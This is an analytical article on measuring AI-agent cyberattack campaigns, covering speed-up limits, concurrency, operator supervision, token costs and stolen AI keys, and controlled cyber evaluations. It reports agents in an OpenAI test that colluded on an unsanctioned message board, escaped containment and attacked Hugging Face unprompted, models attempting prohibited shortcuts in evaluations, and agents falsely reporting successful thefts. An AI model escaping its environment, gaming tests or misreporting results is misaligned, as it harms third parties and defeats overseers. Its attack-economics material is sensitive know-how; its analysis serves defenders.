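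In SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), Meyers attributes the 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds, to an agent of the Chinese-linked group Vault Panda. He also speaks of "an entire intrusion operation conducted in minutes from start to finish". The article doesn't report what the agent had achieved in that time, so the example shows a high tempo but not the time to objective. CrowdStrike sponsored the coverage that included the interview.

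Storm-0940's password guessing shows that an attack can be fast without making progress. Between 10 and 14 October, the group tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026), Microsoft saw no successful login from this activity. At the peak rate, 151,000 attempts would have taken about 52 minutes, so the group worked far below its peak for most of the period.

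Some accounts obscure this failure. Help Net Security mentions the failed logins and the three-hour figure one after the other, under a heading about privileged access. A reader could easily conclude that the guessing led to the access, but the three-hour intrusions must have used another route.

High tempo can reduce an attacker's chance of success. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed" because they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, Help Net Security reports. ARTEX's rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages stand out in a victim's logs. An attacker who slowed the agents down might get further, and the agency warned that future frameworks may be built for stealth. A progress log should record when an attacker gains each new account, machine or privilege, so that an analyst can see whether an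 agent that acts faster also gains access sooner.

### The limit on the total speed-up

Agents can speed up only the work that an operator delegates to them. Suppose an intrusion would take people 100 hours and the operator delegates 80 hours of that work. Even if the agents finished it instantly, people would still need 20 hours for the rest, so the intrusion could be at most five times as fast. Delegating 90 hours would raise the limit to ten times.

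Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If p is the delegated share of the original time and s is how much faster the agents are at that work, the total speed-up is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Agents' speed on delegated work | Total speed-up, 80% delegated | Total speed-up, 90% delegated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 |
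| 38 times | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| No limit | 5 | 10 |

If the operator delegated 80% of the work, an agent that somehow turned ARTEX's entire tempo advantage into progress would already be close to the limit. Delegating more would then help the attacker far more than making the agents faster.

The law uses the automated share of the time that people would originally have needed. Anthropic reported 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 without saying what it was a share of. Only if it is a share of that time does it imply a maximum speed-up of five to ten times. Using a share of commands instead can be badly misleading. In the invented campaign with one operator and one victim, agents issued 96% of the commands, which would imply a maximum speed-up of 25 times. But they replaced only 24 of the 30 hours that skilled people would have needed, or 80%, so the actual maximum was five times. The campaign took 12 hours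 instead of 30, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

The limit also holds only if the remaining human work stays the same. If the operator has to spend five extra hours checking the agents' results, 25 of the original 100 hours remain and the limit falls from five times to four. If the agents' reports let the operator make decisions in half the time, ten hours remain and the limit rises to ten times. People can also do some of their work while the agents are running, which shortens the elapsed time further.

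The limit can be used to test claims such as Unit 42's comparison of two weeks with ten hours. If the speed-up was 34-fold, people did at most about 3% of the original work, unless their part also became faster or ran in parallel with the agents' part. An eightfold speed-up would allow them up to 12.5%, which is much easier to reconcile with an operator who chose the target and then negotiated the ransom.

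Waiting limits the speed-up in the same way as human work. In Kaspersky's case, the agent was visibly active for about six of the 72 to 96 hours between its installation and control of the domain. If it had done all that work instantly, the attackers would have gained control only 6 to 8% sooner.

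## Counting concurrent targets and agents

A campaign of slow intrusions can still achieve a lot if enough of them run at once. Companies that describe attacks rarely publish this number, called concurrency. They usually give the total number of targets for the whole campaign, and readers may assume that all of them were attacked at the same time.

### Five ways to count targets

Analysts use the word "targets" for at least five different numbers. The figures on the right come from an invented campaign.

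| Count | An organisation counts if | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed | The attacker named it as a target | 400 |
| Attempted | The attacker tried to get in | 250 |
| Compromised | Evidence shows that the attacker gained access | 20 |
| Exploited further | The attacker used the access, for example to install a backdoor or reach another machine | 5 |
| Active at one moment | An operator or agent was working on it at that moment | 12 at the peak |

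These attackers got into 8% of the organisations they attempted and 5% of those they listed, so anyone who quotes a success rate should give the two counts it was calculated from. The peak of 12 can't be calculated from the other four numbers because it depends on when each attack began and ended.

The unit can also change within a sentence. The security company Acronis found the files of a lone operator who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that in Thailand the agents found 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three. The success rate is 7% if "three" refers to universities, or 0.6% if it refers to targets, which were presumably individual systems. It is also unclear how many of the 489 targets the agents attacked.

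### The Vapor Panda campaign

CrowdStrike has tracked Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group, since 2021, but first saw it use AI tools in an intrusion on 17 October 2026. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller, the server that directs the agents, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications providers, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. Several of these sectors were new for the group.

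A main agent assigned work to planning and worker agents, which recorded their findings in a shared store. When one route into a network failed, they tried another. National Law Review quotes CrowdStrike as writing that the agents pursued "multiple attack paths in parallel", including through web applications, cloud services and mail systems. An operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

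CrowdStrike confirmed further activity at nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy. The total of about 140 compromised organisations includes cases of only moderate confidence (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). The campaign's success rate across 200 targets is therefore about 70% using the total, or 4.5% using only the nine organisations with confirmed further activity.

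The nine are organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did after getting in, but it may have confirmed access alone at others. The 140 include both confirmed and probable cases, so neither number gives the rate of confirmed compromise. If the other 131 were all probable cases and "moderate confidence" means a 60 to 80% chance of being right, the expected number of compromises would be about 88 to 114, or 44 to 57% of the targets.

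That calculation gives only an average, and many of the judgements could be wrong at once if they rest on the same kind of evidence. The agents' own reports would be poor evidence. Check Point's researchers found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases, including one from a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the agents in that campaign recorded 230 findings but earned the attacker nothing, and they sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft. It would help to know how many of the 140 depend on the transcripts CrowdStrike had from Vapor Panda's agents.

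Nine is probably an undercount, because CrowdStrike sees little of networks that don't run its software. If it could see inside only 40 of the 200 organisations, nine would be 23% of those it could see, compared with 4.5% of all 200.

A 70% success rate would be unusually high against foreign ministries and defence companies. Microsoft reported that most of Storm-0940's attempts with the same framework failed. One possible explanation is that the count of 200 excludes organisations that the agents scanned briefly and dropped, which would make the campaign look smaller and more successful than it was.

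One controller does not necessarily mean one person, because several people could share it or work in shifts. CrowdStrike wrote only that the agents' breadth "likely enables a single operator" to attack more targets at once than manual work would allow.

### Average concurrency from Little's law

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Korean reporters that AI tools had given Vapor Panda the ability to target hundreds of organisations simultaneously, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The published totals are not enough to determine whether it targeted that many at once in October, but a formula from queueing theory gives the conditions this would require.

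Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, relates the average number of things in a system to how often they arrive and how long they stay:

L = λ × W

If 20 customers enter a shop each hour and each stays 15 minutes, the shop has five customers in it on average. In a campaign, λ is the number of new targets per day and W is the average time each target stays active. Vapor Panda attacked about 200 targets in 11 days, or about 18 a day. The times per target below are assumptions.

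| Assumed time per target | Average number active at once |
| --- | --- |
| 3 hours | 2 |
| 1 day | 18 |
| 11 days | 200 |

All 200 targets could have been active throughout only if the agents started on every target on the first day and kept working on each until the last day. If each target took three hours, the group usually had only about two attacks running, which a small team could have handled by hand.

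The formula works best when each attack is short compared with the period observed. If attacks last several days, many will still be running when the records end, and counting their full length would overstate concurrency. Adding up only the time that falls within the period, then dividing by the period's length, corrects this.

For a campaign that used Cairn, another open-source agent framework, concurrency can be estimated from a reported duration instead of an assumed one. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents through an exposed installation. In about three weeks, from 25 September to mid-October 2026, they tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours.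 The time spent on failed attempts is missing. If they took just as long, about 55 sites were under attack at any moment. If the agents gave up on each of them after an hour, the average was about seven, or one-eighth as many.

Counting the sites is also different from counting the companies that owned them. The household appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the hacker had reached a standalone site with product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier.

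Little's law gives average concurrency, but the actual number can vary a lot over time. A campaign with an average of 18 might have 40 attacks running in the afternoon and none at night. With a full event log, an analyst can count the active targets at each moment and report the peak as well as the average. The analyst also has to decide whether a target counts as active during long pauses. Kaspersky's case was open for more than two weeks but had visible work on only a few days, so it would add far more to a count of open intrusions than to a count of targets being worked on.

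Attackers have reached new targets at a high rate before. In July 2025, attackers compromised more than 400 organisations in five days through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, according to SC Media's *China-backed Storm-2603 deployed ransomware via SharePoint zero-days* (2025). That is about 80 break-ins a day, compared with 18 attempts a day for Vapor Panda, and the reported explanation was unpatched flaws, not AI agents. But those attackers could use much the same method at each organisation, while Vapor Panda's agents often had to find different methods.

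### How many attacks one operator can supervise

Even if agents can attack many targets at once, an operator who has to approve or correct their work can become the bottleneck. Researchers who study how many robots one person can control use a measure called fan-out. It takes N, the time a robot can usefully work without attention, and A, the time the person then has to spend on it:

Fan-out = N ÷ A + 1

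While one robot works for N minutes, the person can attend to N ÷ A others. Adding the first robot gives the total.

The formula also applies to agents. In Anthropic's example of exploitation by GTG-1002, agents worked for one to four hours and operators reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. The fan-out therefore ranges from 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 to 240 ÷ 2 + 1 = 121, which is the number of attacks on separate targets that one operator could supervise in parallel. If the longer runs also had the longer reviews, the range would be 25 to 31.

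The range is so wide because fan-out, the number of engagements per operator, depends on the small part of the work that people still do. Fan-out equals 1 ÷ (1 − the agents' share of the time). In the same example, that share is between 86 and 99%, so fan-out varies 17-fold.

These values are all upper limits because they assume that each set of agents finishes just as the operator becomes free. In practice, several will finish together and have to wait. If an operator runs seven engagements, with working and review times that vary randomly around averages of 60 and 10 minutes, a standard queueing model gives an average of 4.9 engagements at work, 0.8 under review and 1.3 waiting. Together, the seven make as much progress as 5.7 would without any waiting.

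Errors lower fan-out by lengthening reviews. GTG-1002's operators had to check for invented results, and if this lengthened the average review from 10 to 20 minutes, fan-out would drop from seven to four. Switching between engagements also takes time, because the operator has to remember what each set of agents was doing. This lowers fan-out much more when reviews are short than when they take ten minutes. Five minutes of catching up before each two-minute review would lower the highest value from 121 to 35.

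How agents exchange information also affects how many targets an operator can handle. In the Acronis case, the 12 agents did not interact with each other. The operator coordinated them, so every result that one agent needed from another took some of the operator's attention. Vapor Panda's agents used a shared store instead, which should have left their operator free to handle more targets.

Combining Little's law with fan-out gives an estimate of how many people a campaign needs. If Vapor Panda had 18 targets active on average and each operator could handle seven, it needed three operators on duty at all times. With a fan-out of 25, it needed only one at a time. Both estimates use GTG-1002's review times, and an operator willing to let some agents sit idle could keep more targets open than either fan-out allows for.

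If nobody reviews the agents' work, computing power and money limit the number of parallel attacks, rather than fan-out. In the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages on 292 objectives, and the operator gave no further prompts after setting the initial goals. The lack of supervision may also have hurt the campaign, since nobody told the agents that the thefts they reported had not happened.

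### Agents and targets

The number of agents in a campaign is a poor measure of the number of targets. The security company TrendAI investigated an operation that ran 44 AI agents on CyberStrikeAI, the framework from Kaspersky's case. In a short period in October 2026, the operation checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. It produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with a separate log of evidence.

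The ratio of 44 agents to 19 organisations, about 2.3, has no clear meaning because the agents covered different stages, from reconnaissance to writing reports. If all 44 worked on one organisation before moving to the next, there was only one active target at a time. If most were specialists that ran only when needed, only a handful of agents may have been active at once. The operation examined all 19 organisations, but TrendAI did not describe them all as breached.

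In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked a single company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were part of an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, which was meant to run in a closed environment. They set up an unsanctioned message board on a shared server, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, though no person had told them to attack it.

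*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. The counts draw on records that few investigators of a criminal campaign will ever have: more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026).

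An early outside report, Tech Wire Asia (2026), attributed the attack in July to "an autonomous AI agent". The commands a victim sees don't show whether one agent or 700 produced them. Hugging Face could count actions, and it reconstructed about 17,600, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents. At the 1,500 commands an hour that Meyers reported for ARTEX, one installation could issue as many in 12 hours, although an action and a command may not be the same unit. A count of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much work an attack involved.

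The 700 is also a total of participants, and fewer may have been active at any one time. An analyst should distinguish the number of agents that a framework defines, the number that ran during the campaign, and the largest number that ran at once.

Adding agents against one target helps only to the extent that they try different things. Suppose each approach has a 0.5% chance of working. If 700 agents each tried a different and independent approach, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%. If the 700 agents tried only 50 such approaches between them, the chance would be 22%. A shared message board can reduce this duplication, and it also lets every agent use what the others find.

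Counts of installations also don't measure the number of campaigns or targets. The Internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 hosts with an exposed ARTEX console, but about 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) gives the remainder as roughly 815 distinct-looking deployments. One group can run several consoles, and some may belong to authorised testers. A single console can also serve many targets, as when Vapor Panda used one for more than 200.

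### ConnectWise and its customers

Storm-0940's attack through ConnectWise involved far more organisations than Vapor Panda's campaign but needed far fewer separate break-ins, because the group could try the credentials of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service on every customer's Microsoft account. It is not known how the group obtained the credentials.

The published figures come from Microsoft and Huntress, the security company that first detected the activity. They count tenants, which are organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud.

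| What happened | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted sign-in | More than 2,250 tenants | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Almost 1,000 tenants | Huntress, 17 October |
| Successful sign-in | More than 300 | Huntress, 17 October |
| Confirmed unauthorised sign-in | 162 tenants | Huntress, 16 October |
| Further activity inside | "Multiple", no total | Microsoft |

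The figure of 300 could refer to tenants or sign-ins. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* seems to mean tenants, while Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) refers to successful attempts. If the figure refers to sign-ins, all 300 could have occurred at the 162 confirmed tenants, an average of about two per tenant.

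Other sources repeated Microsoft's count of attempted sign-ins as a count of breaches. Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to" more than 2,250 tenants. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI described a compromise that gave access to more than 2,250 tenants. Infobae reported in its headline that the hackers breached more than 2,250 companies, about 14 times the 162 confirmed cases in the article. The FBI's wording is defensible if it means access that the stolen credentials could have allowed. But Microsoft cautions that even a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the attackers read or took any data.

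Concurrency during the sign-ins may have been close to one. Huntress saw the attackers go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign that a script was working from a list. Microsoft recorded more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four application credentials, or at least one every 1.2 seconds. At that pace, one pass through 2,250 tenants would take about 45 minutes. If each sign-in lasted a second, Little's law gives an average of about 0.8 tenants active at once.

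Microsoft's text also gives a much higher rate for the 2,250 tenants, 2,900 attempts a minute, which is enough to try each one once in 47 seconds. The same number appears in the report as the peak of the group's failed password guessing at eight organisations, and The Vanguard USA gives it for both activities. It fits the password guessing much better than sign-ins a few seconds apart.

The best way to measure capacity is to record how many separate routes the attackers had to find and how many organisations each route exposed. ConnectWise was one route that exposed more than 2,250. Attackers were already reaching many organisations through a single route before AI agents. In 2021, according to The Record, the criminal group REvil compromised 60 direct customers of the software provider Kaseya and through them hit around 1,500 other businesses, or about 25 for each direct customer. Vapor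 Panda's agents used different techniques at different organisations, so its 200 targets probably represent many more separate routes than Storm-0940's 2,250 tenants do.

Victims of a single breach also tend to share the same outcome. ConnectWise, for example, could cut off the stolen route for all its customers at once by suspending the service. In some tenants, though, the attackers had already changed the credentials of other applications and tried to raise their own privileges, and Huntress found newly planted credentials that would not expire until 2028. Because closing the original route does not remove this kind of access, an analyst should count each of these tenants as a separate intrusion once the attackers have it.

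## Measuring the resources a campaign consumes

When nobody supervises the agents, the number of targets an attacker can take on depends largely on what each attempt costs. Published cost figures usually cover only the use of the AI model and leave out the operator's time, the servers, and whatever the attacker built, bought or stole beforehand.

### What to count

| Resource | Unit | Easily missed |
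| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator work | Hours, by level of skill | Checking results, selling data |
| Model use | Tokens, by model | Failed and abandoned attempts |
| Computing and network infrastructure | Server-hours, domains, traffic | Servers that belong to victims |
| Access | Passwords, keys and footholds in hand at the start | Access gained in an earlier campaign |
| Preparation | Hours and money | Free software written by others |

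Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each a short word or part of a longer one. Developers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads (input) than for those it writes (output).

Preparation is the hardest resource to assign to one campaign. If an operator spends 200 hours building an agent framework and uses it in 20 campaigns, each campaign's share is 10 hours. An analyst estimating what the next campaign will require can ignore the 200 hours, because the operator has already spent them, but an analyst measuring what it took to become this capable should count them all. Free software can almost eliminate this preparation. Anthropic found that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the structure that a state-sponsored group had to build for itself in 2025.

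Each resource also needs two values, its market price and the price the attacker paid. A rented server might cost $50 a month and a hijacked one nothing, but both can run the same agents. The market price is therefore better for comparing the capacity of two campaigns, while the price paid helps explain why an attacker thought a campaign worthwhile.

### The Cairn operator's $5,000

Some of the most detailed public cost figures concern a Chinese-speaking operator who used Cairn agents to attack online shops in the autumn of 2026. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report republished by NDTV, puts the token cost at roughly $5,000 for attacks on more than 1,200 sites, which breached 100 companies. That is about $4 per site attacked and at most $50 per company breached, excluding labour and infrastructure.

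The $5,000 is an estimate by Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, and TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that no bill confirms it. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that NorForge put the average cost at about $5 per task, including failed and abandoned tasks, and the average success rate at about 10%. Dividing $5 by 10% also gives $50, but both results may well come from the same estimate of token use, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

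The 10% is an average across several groups with different tasks. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that this operator ran 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects that NorForge tracked. At $5 each, the operator's projects would have cost about $5,700, or $57 per breach for 100 breaches. The difference is small for an estimate this rough.

A wrong assumption about the model could change the cost estimate far more. Reuters describes a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, but Claude Code is a tool that can run on other companies' models, so this need not mean two models with two prices. The component that carried out the tasks had a name combining "claudecode" with "deepseek-v4.1-flash", a low-cost model, and Fagerland inferred that the tool was running on that model. If the name was wrong or out of date and some of the work went to a more expensive model, $5,000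 could be much too low.

The cost per success also depends on what counts as success. The agents' task was to run code on a shop's server and install a backdoor. Reuters could not establish how much data the operator took, if any. Besides SharkNinja, two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins. Deere, the farm equipment maker, said it had dealt with the incident and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. If only half of the 100 breaches were real, each real breach cost $100 in tokens. If all were real but only one in ten produced payment data that the operator could sell, each useful theft cost $500.

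Labour could easily cost more than the tokens. The operator's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, but somebody also had to set up 14 Cairn control panels and decide what to do with the results. In a hypothetical case, 40 hours of work at $25 an hour and 14 servers at $20 each would add $1,280 and bring the total to about $63 per breach. At 200 hours, labour would cost as much as all the tokens.

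The campaign probably fits the budget of RAND's second level of operational capacity, which allows one person several weeks and up to $10,000. RAND's scale does not measure the number of targets, so the level does not reflect that this operator attacked more than 1,200 sites.

### Including the failures

An attacker can't pay only for the attempts that work, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. If a successful attempt costs s, a failed one costs f, and a share p of attempts succeed, the cost per success is

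C = s + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a successful attempt costs $14, a failed attempt costs $4 and one attempt in ten succeeds. There are then nine failures for each success, so the total cost per success is $14 + 9 × $4 = $50. An analyst who looked only at the successful attempts would report $14. These prices are invented, but they fit NorForge's average of $5 per task.

Failures may cost more than successes if the agents keep running when they should stop. One project that NorForge tracked ran for more than five days, whereas the average attack took less than 23 hours. An operator can save money by setting a time limit, but a 12-hour limit would also end some attacks that would have succeeded within the next hour.

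If no attempt has succeeded, the cost per success can't be calculated, and reporting only the total spent would make the campaign look cheap. An analyst can instead estimate a minimum cost per success. After n independent attempts without a success, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If 300 attempts at $5 each all fail, the total spent is $1,500, the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%, and the cost per success is above about $500.

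### Pricing 1.4 billion tokens

In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, according to Help Net Security. The count excludes tokens read by the worker agents and tokens written by any agent, so the intrusion's total was higher.

SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports that Google found stolen AI access advertised on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, 1.4 billion tokens would cost between $140 and $35,000, so the token count alone gives almost no idea of the cost. These prices are also only a reference, since there is no public evidence that Vapor Panda bought its access on those marketplaces.

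Agents read so much text partly because the framework typically sends the model the instructions and earlier findings again at each step, along with the latest result. If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, it reads about 11.9 million tokens over 100 steps, but only 218,000 of them (about 2%) are new.

Many developers store input they have already processed, called cached input, and charge less when a customer sends it again. If a share h of the input is cached and costs a fraction r of the normal price, the average input price is (1 − h + h × r) times the normal price. The example below assumes that 90% of the input is cached and costs a tenth of the normal price.

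| Normal price per million tokens | 1.4 billion tokens, nothing cached | 1.4 billion tokens, 90% cached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | $140 | $27 |
| $1 | $1,400 | $266 |
| $25 | $35,000 | $6,650 |

The share of Vapor Panda's input that was cached is not public. Sellers of stolen access may charge the same price for all tokens, so caching might save the attacker no money. An analyst with the full records should report new input, cached input and output separately. New input and output also indicate how much work the agents did better than total tokens do, because resending a long history a hundred times inflates the total without adding any findings.

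The choice of model affects the cost even more than caching does. Vapor Panda relied mostly on DeepSeek, so its cost was probably nearer the bottom of the range, but it also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. If 90% of the tokens went to a model at $0.10 per million and 10% to one at $10 per million, the total would be $1,526, and the second model would account for 92% of it. The attacker who targeted South Korean banks also used more than one model.

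A model with a higher price per token can be cheaper overall. If it costs ten times as much per token as another model but needs a twentieth of the tokens, the total cost is half as much. It may also succeed more often, which would further lower the cost per success.

The model name in a log isn't enough to determine the price of a request. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a framework that could send requests either to official providers or to private servers offering access to Claude and DeepSeek-compatible models, so two requests to the same model could have different prices. The name can also be false. Anthropic found that GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to another company's model.

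### Campaigns that run on stolen access

Using AI services through someone else's account is called LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). A key is the string of characters that identifies a customer to a model's developer. Anthropic notes that an attacker with a stolen key can sell it, run agents at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's.

A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The campaign targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for keys, then spread the agents' requests across the keys it found. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list.

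The hacktivist paid nothing for tokens, so the token cost per success was zero. It would still have been zero if the agents had used a hundred times as many. If they used 2 billion tokens at an ordinary price of $3 per million, those tokens would be worth $6,000, or about $430 for each of the 14 organisations, and the owners of the keys would have paid for them.

Stolen keys are not quite free for the attacker either. Building the scanner took time, and using up a key that would have sold for $200 costs the attacker $200 in lost income. The supply is also uncertain, because owners can cancel their keys. One key lasted the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates about three weeks.

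Stolen keys hide who is using a model, which also makes a campaign's resources harder to measure. An analyst who totals tokens by account might see ten customers who were each somewhat busier than usual and miss the campaign. A developer can find the campaign's total for its own models only by linking the accounts.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, stole an AI vendor's keys for several AI providers by tricking the vendor's test environment into exposing them. The attack software then switched automatically from the actor's own keys to the stolen ones and continued against the vendor and unrelated targets. The actor's spending per attack would have fallen at that point, although the agents needed just as much computing as before. If an attacker spends $600 on tokens for the first ten targets and then uses $1,800 of a victim's tokens on thirty more, the attacker has paid an average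 of $15 per target, but the campaign has consumed $60 of tokens per target.

GTG-50020 later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure. It had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes, which spread the cost of finding the method over many attacks. If finding it cost $900 in tokens and each repetition cost $30, thirty attacks would cost an average of $60 each, but the next one would cost only $30.

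The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen approaches to it failed. The campaign therefore used resources without any success by that measure, but if stolen keys count as success, it succeeded early and with few resources.

A count of requests is a poor substitute for a count of tokens. CrowdStrike described an intruder who gained administrator rights over a company's cloud account, unlocked its access to AI models and sent nearly 200,000 requests, according to SiliconANGLE. At $1 per million tokens, those requests would cost about $200 if each used 1,000 tokens and about $20,000 if each used 100,000.

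### When small targets become worth attacking

An attempt pays off on average if the value of a success exceeds the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. With the Cairn operator's approximate figures of $5 per attempt and a 10% success rate, that threshold is $50. If a person needed eight hours per attempt at $30 an hour and succeeded equally often, it would be $2,400. Attacking a small shop whose data would bring in $500 would therefore lose money on average if done by hand, but agents would make it profitable even if they succeeded only 2% of the time.

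Cheaper attempts barely change an attacker's interest in the most valuable targets. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data, enough to justify paying for weeks of skilled work. Anthropic argues that AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves the possible payoffs largely unchanged, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". A little income can also pay for many more attempts. At $5 per attempt, $2,000 would cover 400. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected that amount as a reward for reporting flaws to a company the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

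The threshold rises if people have to turn each break-in into money. Two hours of work at $30 an hour to sort and sell the data would add $60 per success and raise the agents' threshold from $50 to $110. More than half of that would be human labour, which cheaper tokens would not reduce. A hundred breaches would also take 200 hours to exploit, so an operator working alone might leave many of them unused. If many attackers sold data from small shops, its price could fall, and some of those shops would again cost more to attack than they would yield.

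## Comparing AI systems in controlled tests

In a controlled test, an evaluator compares two AI systems as attackers by giving them the same task under the same conditions. Real campaigns are a poor way to make this comparison because their operators, targets and budgets also differ. "System" here means a model together with its agent framework, since neither can attack anything alone.

### Conditions to hold fixed

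| Condition | Example setting | What a difference can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | The same simulated network | Give one system easier targets |
| Agent framework | The same version and tools | Make a better framework look like a better model |
| Token budget | 100 million tokens per run | Cut off one system's longest tasks |
| Clock limit | 10 hours | Let one system try more routes |
| Parallel agents | At most eight | Turn 10 hours into 80 agent-hours |
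| Human help | None after launch | Replace the hardest step with a hint |
| Defenders | Monitoring that ends the run after an alert | Favour a noisy system where nobody is watching |
| Rule for success | Full control of the network, counted per run | Turn one lucky run into "solved" |

An evaluator should compare models within the same framework, and frameworks using the same model. Results from different benchmarks rarely allow either comparison. Siddik notes that cyber benchmarks differ in their tasks, frameworks and success rules, and that none of them estimates real-world risk.

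The token budget matters more than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that extra budget rarely changed results until recently, because many models soon got stuck. Newer models keep making progress as the budget grows. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

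Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 71 runs with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Tests should compare models at equal token budgets to measure what they can do, and at equal spending to measure what an attacker can afford.

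Evaluators need to define success with the same care. A system that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, so a system reported to have "solved" a task may usually fail at it. Evaluators also have to read the transcripts before they count a success, because every model examined for AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts.

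It is also worth recording whether the agents had Internet access and whether the developer's misuse filters were on. Siddik cites a test in which Anthropic's models had live Internet access, although their instructions described an offline simulation.

### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network for testing attacks, with about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of the network). The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

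In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

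Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a model's name alone does not identify which version an evaluator tested. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that partners also received the later version, so someone who looked up only the April result would have underestimated the model those partners had.

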